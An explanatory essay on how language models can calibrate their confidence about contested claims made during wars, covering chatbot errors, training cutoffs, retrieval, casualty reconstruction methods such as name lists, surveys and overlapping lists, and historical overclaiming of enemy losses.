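# How AI systems should weigh contested claims made during active wars

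## What a wartime claim is, and what calibration asks of a language model

A wartime claim is a statement of fact about an armed conflict, made while the fighting goes on, for example that a missile hit a hospital, that 300 soldiers died, or that one side has captured a town. Defence ministries, armed groups, rescue services, residents and reporters all make such claims, often within minutes of the event and often on evidence that nobody else can inspect. Errors may take years to correct, and some are never corrected.

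Wartime claims now come from an unusually large number of wars. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group that counts deaths in organised violence, recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in records going back to 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). Eight were between states, including Russia and Ukraine, and India and Pakistan. UCDP estimated that organised violence killed about 244,600 people that year, at least 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

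Many people ask chatbots about such claims. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. According to Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025), hundreds of users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, about a video of a bombed airport during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. They wanted to know whether the video was real. It was AI-generated. Grok's replies ranged from "likely shows real damage" to "likely not authentic", sometimes minutes apart, and the evidence cannot have supported both levels of confidence.

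Wartime claims were hard to judge long before language models existed. In *On War*, written in the early nineteenth century, the Prussian officer Clausewitz held that much of the information obtained in war is contradictory, even more is false, and most is doubtful. He rejected the maxim that one should trust only certain information, because a commander who followed it would have nothing to go on, and thought officers had to judge by probability instead. Calibration measures how well such judgments match what turns out to be true.

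### Who originates a claim, and who carries it

A *belligerent claim* is a factual claim about a war that originates with one of its parties, no matter which outlet repeats it. The term applies whether the claim is true or false. An army's count of enemy dead and a death toll from a health ministry run by one of the parties are both belligerent claims, although they may deserve very different degrees of trust.

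A *contested claim* is one that another party or a credible observer disputes and that has not yet been settled. Many claims are both belligerent and contested, but a claim can be only one of these. When a navy admits losing a ship and nobody disagrees, the claim is belligerent but uncontested. When a government rejects a United Nations estimate of civilian deaths, the estimate is contested but not belligerent, because no party to the war produced it. Airwars' *Methodology*, the rulebook of a group that monitors civilian harm from military action, uses "contested" more narrowly, for incidents with competing claims of responsibility. The definition used here also covers disputes about the number of dead. An undisputed claim can still be false, since the other side may lack the means to check it or any reason to object.

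The source of a claim is the person or body that the information originates from, and the outlet is the organisation that publishes it. UCDP's event data records the two in separate fields, and a coder may enter "police", "eyewitnesses" or "rebel spokesman" as the source. When Reuters, Agence France-Presse, the Associated Press and Xinhua publish the same figure, all four may have taken it from a single source.

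Sources are independent only when their errors do not share a cause. Suppose a spokesman's claims of a certain type prove false three times in ten. If four outlets repeat one of them, the chance that it is false is still 30%. If four witnesses were each wrong three times in ten, for unrelated reasons, the chance of all four being wrong together would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or below 1%. Clausewitz warned that false reports that confirm and embellish one another can lead an inexperienced officer into folly, whereas contradictory reports at least prompt scrutiny.

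### Four kinds of claim

When judging whether claims are true, it helps to sort them by what they assert rather than by how the press presents them. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), a collection of reporting on the war in Ukraine, sorts claims by presentation into six types, including "factual" for a statement without attribution, "attributed" for one that names its source, and "disputed". This suits the study of journalism, but an editor who deletes "the ministry said" changes a claim's type without making the claim any more or less likely to be true. The examples below come from a war between two invented countries, Arland and Borland.

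| Kind of claim | Invented example | Form of a calibrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| That an event happened | "An explosion hit the railway station at Velm on Tuesday morning." | A probability |
| How many people died, or how much equipment was lost | "The explosion killed 41 people." | A range, with a probability that the true number lies inside it |
| Who did it | "Arland fired the missile." | A probability for each candidate, accident included |
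| What military effect it had | "The strike has halted Borland's supply trains for a month." | A probability, once the terms have a fixed meaning |

Even the first kind of claim has several parts. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2025) defines an event as an incident in which an organised actor used armed force against another organised actor or against civilians, with at least one direct death at a specific place and date. A claim can be right about the explosion and wrong about the date. Numbers are often not tied to a single event. UCDP gives the example of a government statement that 29 people have died over six days in a number of clashes. Coders cannot break that total down into incidents, and UCDP grades such reports as less clear.

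Claims about military effect pose a different problem because their wording can be ambiguous. "Halted" might mean that no trains ran or that fewer did, so two analysts with the same evidence could disagree until someone defines the word.

Headlines usually bundle the kinds. "Arland kills 41 in strike on Velm station" asserts an event, a number and a culprit, and the probability of the whole is the product of the parts, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

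P(event, culprit and number) = P(event) × P(culprit, given the event) × P(number, given both).

With 95% for the event, 80% for the culprit and 50% for a toll close to 41, the headline as a whole has a probability of 38%. If a model simply calls the headline true or false, readers can't tell that the explosion is nearly certain while the toll has only an even chance of being close to right. A single verdict also encourages the common mistake of concluding that the attack never took place because the number was wrong.

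### What calibration asks

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition, that a fraction *p* of the predictions a model makes with confidence *p* are correct. For example, about 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence should prove true. Likewise, if a model attaches 80% confidence to each of its ranges for a death toll, about eight in ten of those ranges should contain the number later established. Calibration can therefore be judged only across many answers.

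Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability of being true to 50 wartime claims and 60% to another 50. If later inquiry finds that 45 of the first group and 30 of the second were true, the model was perfectly calibrated on those claims. If only 30 of the first group were true, it was badly overconfident, because the claims it rated 90% likely were true only 60% of the time.

Accuracy is different from calibration. Suppose a second model calls all 100 claims true without qualification. It is right 75 times, but a reader can't tell its 25 errors from its correct answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that if two models are each right 90% of the time, the one whose confidence tracks its correctness is far more useful, because its low confidence shows readers which answers are likely to be wrong.

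Calibration alone is not enough either. A third model could give 75% to each of the 100 claims and be perfectly calibrated, since 75 of them are true, but its answers wouldn't help a reader decide which ones to believe. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this case and uses the term "discrimination" for what the model lacks, which is the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. A useful model needs both calibration and discrimination, and some scoring rules (formulas that grade stated probabilities against outcomes) reward both.

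Hedging does not make a model calibrated, though the two are often confused. *ConflictScore* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting evidence, includes a prompt instructing a model to use phrases such as "some sources suggest" and "it is possible that". The prompt also requires attribution and acknowledgement of conflicting views, which is sensible in a summary. But the phrases don't specify a probability, and one reader may take "some sources suggest" to mean 20% while another takes it to mean 70%. A model that answers "unverified" to all 100 claims will never be wrong, but the reader will learn nothing from its answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class hedging on every response as a failure of calibration, alongside overconfidence. Abstention, or declining to judge whether a claim is true, can be right when there is no evidence to go on, but a model that abstains throughout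 a war also leaves readers no better informed.

Neutrality is partly a real duty. A model should apply the same standard to every party, but that doesn't make the parties' claims equally probable. A model that gave 50% to each of the 100 claims to avoid favouring anyone would be 25 points too low on average, since 75 were true. Splitting the difference between two figures is even worse, because it favours whichever party exaggerates most. If one side reports 50 dead and the other 500, the midpoint is 275. If the second side had reported 1,000, the midpoint would be 525.

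There is little reason to assume that chatbots are already well calibrated. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training, but the later stages that turn them into assistants, including training on human ratings of their answers, make calibration worse even as accuracy improves. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so models can score higher by guessing. The two researchers found no calibration figures in the public technical reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though they present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed cases.

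### How a chatbot comes to know about a war

A chatbot can get facts about a war from its training data, a huge body of text that stops at a date called the *training cutoff*. It can also search for current documents when it answers, which is called *retrieval*.

A war can change a lot between a model's training cutoff and the time someone uses the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a release date of 1 September 2026 and training data up to June, and Anthropic also lists June 2026 for the later Fable 5.2. If a user asks any of these models in December about an offensive that began in October, the model's training data cannot include it.

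The cutoff is also not sharp. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests where models' knowledge ends, found several models with more than one partial cutoff, and notes that a model may state too early a cutoff while inventing events from well after its training. A model can also keep giving old facts after it has learned the new ones. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 redrawing of its administrative map. For one group of places whose change the models had learned, 12 of 16 models still gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time when the prompt included no date. One likely reason is that so much text describes the old map. A village that changed hands shortly before the cutoff would plausibly present the same problem, because years of text would name one army as its holder and only a few weeks of text would name the other.

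Training data are uneven across wars, too. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), which compares the intensity of 22 conflicts with their media coverage, notes that a large news index it uses is heavily skewed towards English and under-records local-language reporting in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. A model trained mainly on English text probably has less information about wars in those regions, so it should give wider ranges for them.

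Failures of training tend to appear as confident statements that are out of date. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) examines one example. Hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, ChatGPT told *Wired* that it had not happened. That version's training data ended in September 2024, so it would have held no record of the raid whether or not the raid took place. The missing record was therefore not evidence either way and should not have lowered the model's estimate that the raid had happened. Two days after the attack, ChatGPT answered the same question correctly because this time it searched. CJR attributes the error to the automated system that decides when a question needs a search. The companies do not disclose how that system works.

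Retrieval gives a model more recent information but introduces other errors. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* that chatbots depend heavily on search for same-day news and that most of their mistakes start with search, often because it returns a related article with different details. In a war, that article may be a morning report that a strike killed 12 people, when the evening report says 30. Less often, a chatbot gives outdated information or drops a qualifier, so that "proposed" becomes "enacted". A wartime equivalent would be dropping "reportedly" from a sentence about who fired. A search can also return ten articles that all rely on one spokesman, and a model that counts outlets will treat them as ten confirmations.

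Better searching cannot remove all of the doubt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous question from uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, which more data or better retrieval could reduce. Who fired a given missile is a question of the second type, because it has an answer. But in the first hours, the evidence may be in a military archive or under rubble, where no search will find it. The model can still draw on accounts in its training data of how similar claims in earlier wars turned out, which give it reason to believe the claim it has retrieved more or less.

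### The question, stated precisely

For any wartime claim, then, the task is to estimate

P(the claim is true, given its kind, its source, the time since the event, and any other evidence).

Where the claim contains a number, the model should give a low and a high figure and state the probability, say 80%, that the true number falls between them. UCDP's event data come close to this format. Högbladh describes low, best and high estimates for each event, which leave out claims that look unreasonable. But these estimates are based on what the sources reported, and they have no stated probability. If every source errs in the same direction, the true number lies outside the range of estimates. A calibrated range has to allow for that, and may need to extend beyond any figure claimed so far.

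Such an estimate starts from past claims of the same kind, made by comparable sources after a comparable delay. One checks each claim against *later reconstruction* (the best account reached afterwards from name lists, archives, surveys or formal inquiries) to see whether it held up and how far off any numbers were. Evidence specific to the new case, such as a video that analysts have matched to a location, then moves the estimate up or down. When there are few past cases or their results conflict, the probability should stay further from 0 and 100%, and the range should be wider.

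## How wartime claims are checked afterwards, and how far the results can be trusted

Every method of reconstructing wartime events afterwards can go wrong, whether researchers list the dead by name, survey households, compare overlapping lists, read the enemy's own loss records or hold an inquiry. In Iraq, two surveys of the same war produced death tolls that differed by 450,000. A model that draws on past wars therefore has to account for how reliable each reconstruction is.

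### Listing the dead by name

Compilers of a list of war deaths by name gather every report of a death they can find and merge those that describe the same person. They then look for evidence of how each person died, and remove anyone who survived or died of causes unrelated to the war. The list may still omit people whose deaths nobody reported, or include duplicates and people who are alive.

The strongest example is the Humanitarian Law Center's *Kosovo Memory Book*, a register of people who died or disappeared because of the war in Kosovo between 1998 and 2000. The Center, a human rights organisation in Belgrade, began collecting evidence in 1998 and later shared the work with a partner organisation in Kosovo. One edition lists 13,548 people, of whom 11,536 were killed, 1,696 disappeared and 316 died from other causes linked to the war, such as a lack of medicine.

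*Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book* (Krüger and Ball, 2014) examined a nearly identical version of the database at the Center's request. The compilers had looked into 18,001 people. They rejected 2,881, including 1,308 who turned out to be alive, and left 1,603 unresolved. To count someone as a war victim, they required a court judgment or at least two independent sources linking the death to the war. Statements from two members of one family did not count as independent. Most victims had far more than two sources, and the most common number was eight.

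Krüger and Ball then compared the register with ten other lists, about half of which the compilers had never seen in full. If the register had large gaps, those lists should have contained people missing from it. Software failed to match more than 4,000 records, but analysts checked some by hand and found most of those on the register under another spelling, a maiden name or a different date. In the last round, the Center's own staff matched 131 of 148 sampled records. The other 17 came from lists the compilers had not seen, and Krüger and Ball judged them too vague or inaccurate to count as missing victims. Even if every such record described a real victim missing from the register, scaling up the samples gives only about 150 deaths, or roughly 1% of the register.

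The unresolved cases also suggest that the register is nearly complete. When the compilers reviewed 36 of them, two were new war victims, 17 were already on the register and 17 had no link to the war. At that rate, all 1,603 unresolved cases would add about 90 names to the register. Krüger and Ball concluded that there were very unlikely to be more than a few tens of undocumented deaths, which would make the register more than 99% complete. UCDP's best estimates for the war, which rely heavily on news reports, total about a third of the killings on the register.

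The total has barely changed since, and the Center now puts it at 13,625 people. The Kosovo government published its first official list in July 2026. The *Preliminary List of Persons Killed, Persons Forcibly Disappeared and Persons Who Died* (2026), by the Institute for Crimes Committed During the War in Kosovo, has 13,227 names. The Institute left out more than 267 cases, mainly deaths outside Kosovo, and was still reviewing 178. These cases could account for most of the difference between the two totals. However, the Institute used the Center's data as one of its sources, so the totals are not independent.

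Even a near-complete list of the dead can leave some questions open. The Humanitarian Law Center's *Response to Inaccurate Claims by Shkëlzen Gashi and the Organizers* accuses an exhibition of wrongly presenting 48 detainees killed at Dubrava as armed. The dispute is about whether the 48 were fighters, not whether they died.

Bosnia has a similar list for its war of 1992 to 1995. According to IWPR's *Bosnia's Book of the Dead*, researchers in Sarajevo documented 97,207 people killed or missing, about half the widely accepted figure of 200,000. Another common figure, 250,000, was a wartime estimate that IWPR says had no empirical basis. Ball, Tabeau and Verwimp (2007) assessed the researchers' database in *The Bosnian Book of Dead*, and Spagat (2014), in *A Triumph of Remembering*, cites their work in judging it likely to be close to complete. The count is still a verified minimum, because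 the list covers only people whose identities and deaths the researchers could sufficiently prove, according to the director of the centre that compiled it (reported in the BiH Dayton Project's *‘Bosnian Book of the Dead’ Published*, a summary of a news report).

### Surveying households

Name lists take years to compile, and many wars never have one. A survey is faster. Researchers pick places at random, then pick households in each place, and ask who lived there when the war began, who has died since and how. They then apply the death rate in the sample to the whole population. If 20 people in a sample of 10,000 died violently, the rate is 0.2%, which gives an estimate of 10,000 violent deaths in a country of five million. Five more violent deaths in the sample would raise the estimate to 12,500.

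Small samples are a particular problem in war because violence is concentrated. A survey of 50 villages may miss every massacre or include several. Spagat notes that such surveys come out too low more often than too high, even when their method is right on average. Most samples contain too few of the worst-hit households, and a minority contain far too many.

Kosovo is a rare case where a survey can be checked against a list. Paul Spiegel and Peter Salama surveyed 50 clusters of 24 households and estimated 12,010 violent deaths up to September 1999. Spagat counted 12,965 in the *Kosovo Memory Book* for the same period. The figures are close, but the survey's 95% confidence interval ran from 5,500 to 18,300, so it would also have been consistent with a list that missed thousands of people. The claim that the list is 99% complete therefore depends on the name matching.

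A confidence interval normally covers only random sampling variation, not errors in who answers or what they report. In *Survey Estimates of Wartime Mortality*, King and Mukaigawara (2025) analyse surveys that ask people about their siblings, and show how interviewing only survivors can hide deaths. Suppose there are two families of four siblings. All four survive in the first family and only one survives in the second, so three of the eight have died, or 37.5%. But four of the five survivors come from the first family. If each survivor reports on all four siblings, including themselves, dividing reported deaths by reported siblings gives 15%. Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to answers from families with few survivors. If the last sibling in the second family had also died, however, no one would be left to interview, and researchers would have to estimate such losses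 indirectly.

Respondents may also exaggerate or conceal deaths for political, financial or military reasons. King and Mukaigawara offer a way to detect and adjust for this, but say they have not solved the problem.

Another weakness of surveys of *excess deaths* is that their results depend on an assumed peacetime death rate. Excess deaths are those beyond the number expected without the war, including deaths from disease and hunger. Suppose 20 people per 1,000 die in a year of war in a country of ten million. Assuming a peacetime rate of 15 per 1,000 gives an estimate of 50,000 excess deaths, while assuming a rate of 18 gives 20,000.

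This issue has had a large effect on estimates of war deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated 5.4 million excess deaths between 1998 and 2007. *Estimating War Deaths* (Spagat, Mack and colleagues, 2009) recounts a critique that rejected the first two of the five surveys behind that figure. The other three implied 2.83 million excess deaths, and using a higher peacetime death rate cut that by more than two million.

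### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

When several incomplete lists exist, statisticians can use the overlap between them to estimate how many deaths none of them recorded. Researchers have used this method, called *multiple systems estimation*, in Kosovo and more recently in Gaza. With two lists, the formula is

estimated total = (names on list A × names on list B) ÷ names on both.

Suppose list A has the names of 600 people who died, list B has 500, and 300 people appear on both. List B contains half of the people on list A. If the lists are independent, list B should also contain half of all the dead, so the total is 500 ÷ 0.5, or 1,000. The two lists together contain 800 people, so about 200 deaths are on neither.

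The table shows what happens to this estimate when something goes wrong. The true total is 1,000 in every row.

| Situation | List A | List B | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 600 | 500 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Both rely on the same hospitals | 600 | 500 | 400 | 750 |
| Each covers a different region best | 600 | 500 | 200 | 1,500 |
| List A contains 60 false names | 660 | 500 | 300 | 1,100 |
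| Misspellings hide 50 of the matches | 600 | 500 | 250 | 1,200 |

The estimate is too low when lists share sources, because they overlap too much, and too high when they cover different communities, because they overlap too little. Spagat points out that false records add more than their own number to the total. In the fourth row, 60 invented names add 100 deaths. With three or more lists, statisticians can detect and model some of the dependence between lists. But if every list tends to miss the same people, such as those in villages that nobody visited, this may be hard to detect from the overlaps.

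In Kosovo the method worked well. A team that included Patrick Ball estimated in 2002 that 10,356 people had died violently between 20 March and 20 June 1999, with a 95% interval of 9,002 to 12,122. The *Kosovo Memory Book* lists 9,790 for those months. Spagat thinks false reports in the early lists may have raised the estimate slightly. Ball also co-wrote the later evaluation of the register, so the estimate and the evaluation are less independent than they look, though other people did the household survey.

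### Enemy records and formal inquiries

Armies keep internal records of their losses because they have to replace equipment, notify families and pay pensions. If the archives later open, historians can check a claim such as "we shot down six aircraft on 4 May" by identifying the enemy units that flew in the area that day and counting the aircraft they lost. This is often the best test of a claim about enemy losses. Loss figures that a government publishes during the war are not equivalent to these records, because they are themselves claims by a warring party.

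Internal records also have gaps and errors. Retreating units burn files, clerks list dead soldiers as missing, and allied militias may keep separate records or none. The result also depends on what counts as "destroyed". Suppose Borland claimed to have destroyed 60 of Arland's tanks, and Arland's records show 20 written off and 15 damaged but repaired. The claim has a reporting factor of 3 if only the write-offs count, and 1.7 if every tank put out of action counts.

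Courts, the United Nations and national commissions can investigate single events in more depth. Their investigators collect physical evidence, question witnesses, test rival explanations and publish their reasons. They are well placed to determine who was responsible, which name lists and surveys often leave open. But a warring party may refuse them access or appoint its own investigators. Criminal courts also require a very high standard of proof, so an acquittal doesn't show that the accused was innocent, let alone that the event never happened.

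Forensic work can take decades. Brunborg, Tabeau and Hetland (2009), in *The 2009 Integrated Report on Srebrenica Missing*, put the dead of the 1995 Srebrenica massacre at approximately 8,000 and noted that the exact total was still unknown. The mass graves had often been disturbed soon after the burials. Counting remains can then mislead, because parts of one body may lie in several places. In Kosovo, for example, the International Commission on Missing Persons issued 151 DNA reports between September 2024 and August 2026, according to its *Progress in Efforts to Resolve Missing Persons Cases from the Kosovo Conflict*. Sixty identified a new person, while 81 linked remains to someone already identified.

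### Iraq, where two surveys disagree

In 2006 Gilbert Burnham and colleagues published a survey in the medical journal *The Lancet* that estimated 601,000 violent deaths in Iraq after the US-led invasion of March 2003. Two years later the Iraq Family Health Survey, which had United Nations funding and technical help from the World Health Organization, estimated 151,000. The two estimates cover nearly the same period, with the *Lancet* figure running to July 2006 and the other to June.

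The designs differed much more. Burnham's team used data from 1,849 households in 47 clusters, while the family health survey covered 9,345 households in nearly a thousand. The 95% range was about 426,000 to 794,000 for Burnham's survey and 104,000 to 223,000 for the family health survey. The ranges are so far apart that chance in which households were picked is very unlikely to explain the gap, so at least one of the surveys must have been biased.

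Spagat and colleagues report that the *Lancet* figure was widely criticised as far too high. One reason to prefer the other survey is that it was larger, so a few unusually violent neighbourhoods could distort it less. *Fifty years of violent war deaths from Vietnam to Bosnia* (Obermeyer, Murray and Gakidou, 2008) lists other objections to the Iraq mortality studies, including biased sampling and politically motivated over-reporting, for example of deaths outside the household. Critics of the *Lancet* survey argued that its interviewers had selected too many homes near main streets, where attacks were more common.

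The lower figure also has weaknesses. Interviewers could not reach about a tenth of their clusters, mostly because of danger, so the researchers had to estimate deaths there from other data. They also raised the total to allow for deaths that families had not mentioned. And because Iraqi ministries ran the survey, some families may have been reluctant to report a killing.

Burnham and colleagues defended high survey estimates by arguing that counts based on reports had rarely found more than 20% of the deaths that surveys found. That may be a good reason to distrust counts based on news, but it isn't a reason to prefer 601,000 to 151,000, because both figures come from surveys. On balance, the lower figure is more credible. However, the true number could lie well outside its stated range, and Spagat, whose work features heavily here, is a long-standing critic of the higher figure. In 2025,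 King and Mukaigawara still gave estimates for the war as ranging from 100,000 to more than 600,000.

Some disagreements are smaller than they look because the two sides count different things. Obermeyer and colleagues used sibling surveys in 13 countries and found, on average, three times as many war deaths as a database compiled at the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Spagat and colleagues replied that this average gave Georgia, with a ratio of 12, the same weight as Vietnam, where far more people died. Dividing the surveys' total by the database's total gives 1.9. The database also counted only battle deaths in conflicts involving a government, so it left out massacres of civilians and fighting between rebel groups. After a rough adjustment for these omissions, the ratio fell to 1.2. A reporting factor has the same problem whenever the claim and the reconstruction cover different deaths,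 places or dates.

### How settled a reconstruction is

Reconstructions can be sorted into five grades, depending on how much doubt remains.

| Grade | State of the evidence | Example | How to score an old claim against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-complete | Records cover almost every case, and separate checks find few gaps | Total deaths in Kosovo | Use the figure as it stands |
| Well documented | A careful list or inquiry exists, but has probably missed some cases | Total deaths in Bosnia | Treat the figure as a minimum and allow for gaps |
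| Bounded | Only estimates exist, but their ranges are compatible | Deaths in Kosovo as known in 2002 | Give the reporting factor as a range |
| Disputed | Serious studies conflict, though the evidence may favour one | Violent deaths in Iraq to mid-2006 | Score the claim against each study and show both results |
| Permanently disputed | The evidence that could decide the matter is lost or never existed | Excess deaths in the Congo | Leave the claim unscored |

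The grades also work for claims without numbers. A claim about who was responsible is graded near-complete when forensic evidence, internal records and an admission all agree. It is graded disputed when inquiries with similar access blame different parties. Each claim needs its own grade, because one war can produce a near-complete death toll and a lasting argument over which of the dead were fighters. Grades can change, as Kosovo's did once the list of names existed.

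Whether a claim counts as an exaggeration can depend on the grade. The figure of 200,000 deaths in Bosnia has a reporting factor of 2.1 against the name list. If the list missed a tenth of the dead, the factor is still about 1.9, so the figure was roughly double the true number either way. But a claim in mid-2006 that 300,000 Iraqis had died violently would have been about twice the family health survey's estimate and about half the *Lancet* survey's.

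## Claims about enemy losses, one's own losses and the success of strikes

On 18 August 1940, during the Battle of Britain, the German air force claimed to have destroyed 147 British aircraft, and the British claimed 144 German ones. According to loss records, the real figures were 68 and 69, so each side had claimed slightly more than twice the enemy's losses. *Overclaiming* means reporting more enemy losses than occurred, whether by mistake or deliberately. Much of the evidence about it comes from air combat, where claims can often be checked against loss records.

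### Why armed forces overclaim

One common cause of inflated claims is double counting. Two pilots fire at the same bomber, both see it fall, and each reports a victory. The problem grows with the number of people shooting. A formation of bombers carries hundreds of gunners, and dozens of them may fire at the same fighter. On 9 October 1942, American bomber crews over northern France claimed to have shot down 56 German fighters, but the Germans had lost one. President Roosevelt repeated the claim in a national broadcast.

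Crews also mistake damage for destruction. An aircraft that dives away trailing smoke may level out near the ground and fly home. In the Korean War, the US Air Force credited a pilot with a victory if gun-camera film showed hits on the enemy aircraft, even when nobody saw it go down. Soviet film graders could confirm a victory if the camera's crosshairs touched the target for two frames. In ground attacks, a wrecked tank can look intact from the air, so several pilots may hit it and each claim a kill. Pilots can also mistake a wooden decoy for a real target.

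Incentives inside the armed forces make such errors harder to catch. Victories bring medals, promotion and prestige, and the people who check a claim may benefit from accepting it. The Soviet film graders often included commanders from the pilot's own unit. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy bodies, which gave every unit a reason to report more. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed American generals who had served there, and most thought units often inflated the count.

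In deliberate propaganda, by contrast, a government publishes a figure that its own staff do not believe. The best evidence is a gap between internal and public numbers. From mid-1943, for example, German communiqués often overstated Allied bomber losses by up to a factor of two, but the air force did not use those figures when crediting its pilots. Huge errors can also be sincere. Japanese fighter pilots at Rabaul, a base in New Guinea, claimed 79 aircraft on a day when American records show six lost, and the Japanese apparently believed the claim.

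These errors multiply. Suppose Arland's pilots hit 20 of Borland's aircraft, but only 10 crash. If the pilots report every hit as a kill, they claim twice the true loss. If two pilots on average claim each aircraft, the total rises to 40, or four times the true loss. A ministry that doubled the number again would announce 80. A correction should therefore divide the claim by some factor, and the range of plausible factors has to be wide.

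### What later evidence showed

The table compares claims from several wars with later figures. It gives more than one factor where the reconstructions disagree.

| Claim | Later figure and its basis | Reporting factor |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of Britain, 1940: Germans claim about 3,600 British aircraft | Just over half as many, from British loss records | Nearly 2 |
| Battle of Britain, 1940: British fighters claim 2,692 German aircraft | Just over half as many, from German loss records, accidents included | Nearly 2 |
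| Northern Europe, June to December 1941: British fighters claim 711 German fighters | 103, from the losses of the two main German units they fought | Up to 6.9 |
| Kursk, 5 to 8 July 1943: Soviet air force claims 878 German aircraft | 97, from German loss records, all causes | 9.1 |
| Korea, 1950 to 1953: American F-86 pilots receive credit for 792 MiGs | About half, if the US Air Force's later review is right; at most 659, from the losses of the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean air forces | About 2; at least 1.2 |
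| Korea, first 16 months of Soviet combat: Soviet units claim 218 F-86s | 36, from American loss records | 6.1 |
| Vietnam, 1965 to 1974: American body count of about 951,000 | About 444,000, from the historian Guenter Lewy; 1.1 million, from the Vietnamese government | 2.1; 0.9 |
| Gulf War, 1991: Patriot missiles intercept 41 of 42 Scuds engaged (98%) | 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel, from a US Army review; 9% with the strongest evidence, from congressional auditors | 1.4 and 2.4; up to 11 |
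| Kosovo, 1999: NATO aircraft destroy about 120 tanks | 93, from NATO's review; 14 wrecks, from a survey on the ground | 1.3; up to 8.6 |

The F-86 claim is better known as a ratio of about 10 victories for every loss, based on 792 MiGs claimed and 78 F-86s lost in air combat. The Air Force's review cut that to 5 to 1, and later research has put it near 2 to 1, or perhaps 1.3 to 1 against Soviet pilots. A victory ratio differs from a reporting factor because it also falls when historians find that more F-86s were combat losses, and the Americans routinely attributed such losses to landing accidents. The factor of 2 in the table assumes that only the number of MiGs changed. The lower bound of 1.2 is more secure because 792 exceeds the total number of MiG-15s that all three opposing air forces lost from all causes.

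For Vietnam, even the direction of the error is uncertain. Lewy started with the official count of 950,765, then took off 30% for exaggeration and a third of the remainder for civilians, which leaves about 444,000. Both deductions are assumptions. In 1995 the Vietnamese government said that 1.1 million communist fighters had died between 1954 and 1975. That figure covers a longer period and includes people whom no American unit could have counted, such as those killed by bombing far from US troops. American units may therefore have exaggerated many reports and still produced a total close to the real number of dead. The reports would still be unreliable, since some of the bodies they counted were civilians.

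The argument over the Patriot, an American missile that shoots down other missiles, was partly about what "intercepted" meant. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles they had engaged. An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" meant the two missiles had crossed paths, which leaves open whether the Scud's warhead survived. Congressional auditors found the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. They did not conclude that the other 91% had failed, because the Army had not collected the data needed to tell. The success rate Bush implied could therefore be up to about 11 times too high. Even if the gap was smaller, his claim went far beyond the evidence.

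Counts of the tanks NATO hit in Kosovo have a similar range, from 14 to 93. The higher figure, from NATO's September 1999 review, is the number of successful strikes that investigators accepted after comparing pilots' reports with video and other intelligence. The lower figure is the number of wrecks they found on the ground. It is a minimum, because Serbian forces could have removed damaged tanks before anyone counted them. The true number of tanks destroyed depends partly on whether "destroyed" includes tanks that could be repaired.

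### Three recent claims without a settled answer

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. Pakistan said at once that it had shot down five Indian aircraft, and has since raised its total to eight. At the end of May, India's chief of defence staff acknowledged that India had lost aircraft, but gave no number and rejected a Pakistani claim of six. In August, the head of India's air force said India had shot down six Pakistani aircraft. Pakistan denied losing any.

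India almost certainly lost at least one aircraft, because it has admitted a loss and a government has little reason to invent one. Outside tallies have put the number nearer three, which would make Pakistan's claim of eight about 2.7 times too high. India's own claim has less public evidence behind it. But both sides fired mostly from their own airspace, so Indian wreckage fell in India and any Pakistani wreckage would have fallen in Pakistan, where India could not collect it. The lack of photographed Pakistani wrecks therefore counts against India's claim, but less than it would if the battle had taken place over India. Neither air force has opened its loss records, so both claims remain contested.

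The Israeli military said in January 2025 that it had killed nearly 20,000 fighters in Gaza. In August 2025, the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that a classified Israeli intelligence database had listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May. The military's January figure was about 2.2 times as high. The military disputed the reported figures.

Like other lists of names, the database is probably incomplete. If its names are right, the public claim was at most 2.2 times the true number of deaths. The gap between the internal and public figures resembles the one in the German communiqués, but it doesn't prove deliberate exaggeration, because officials may have sincerely added an estimate for fighters they couldn't name. The public claim was probably too high, but a model should not present 8,900 as the number of fighters killed.

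Within hours of the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, President Trump said that they had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. In a leaked early assessment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by months. The CIA's director said that rebuilding key facilities would take years, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years.

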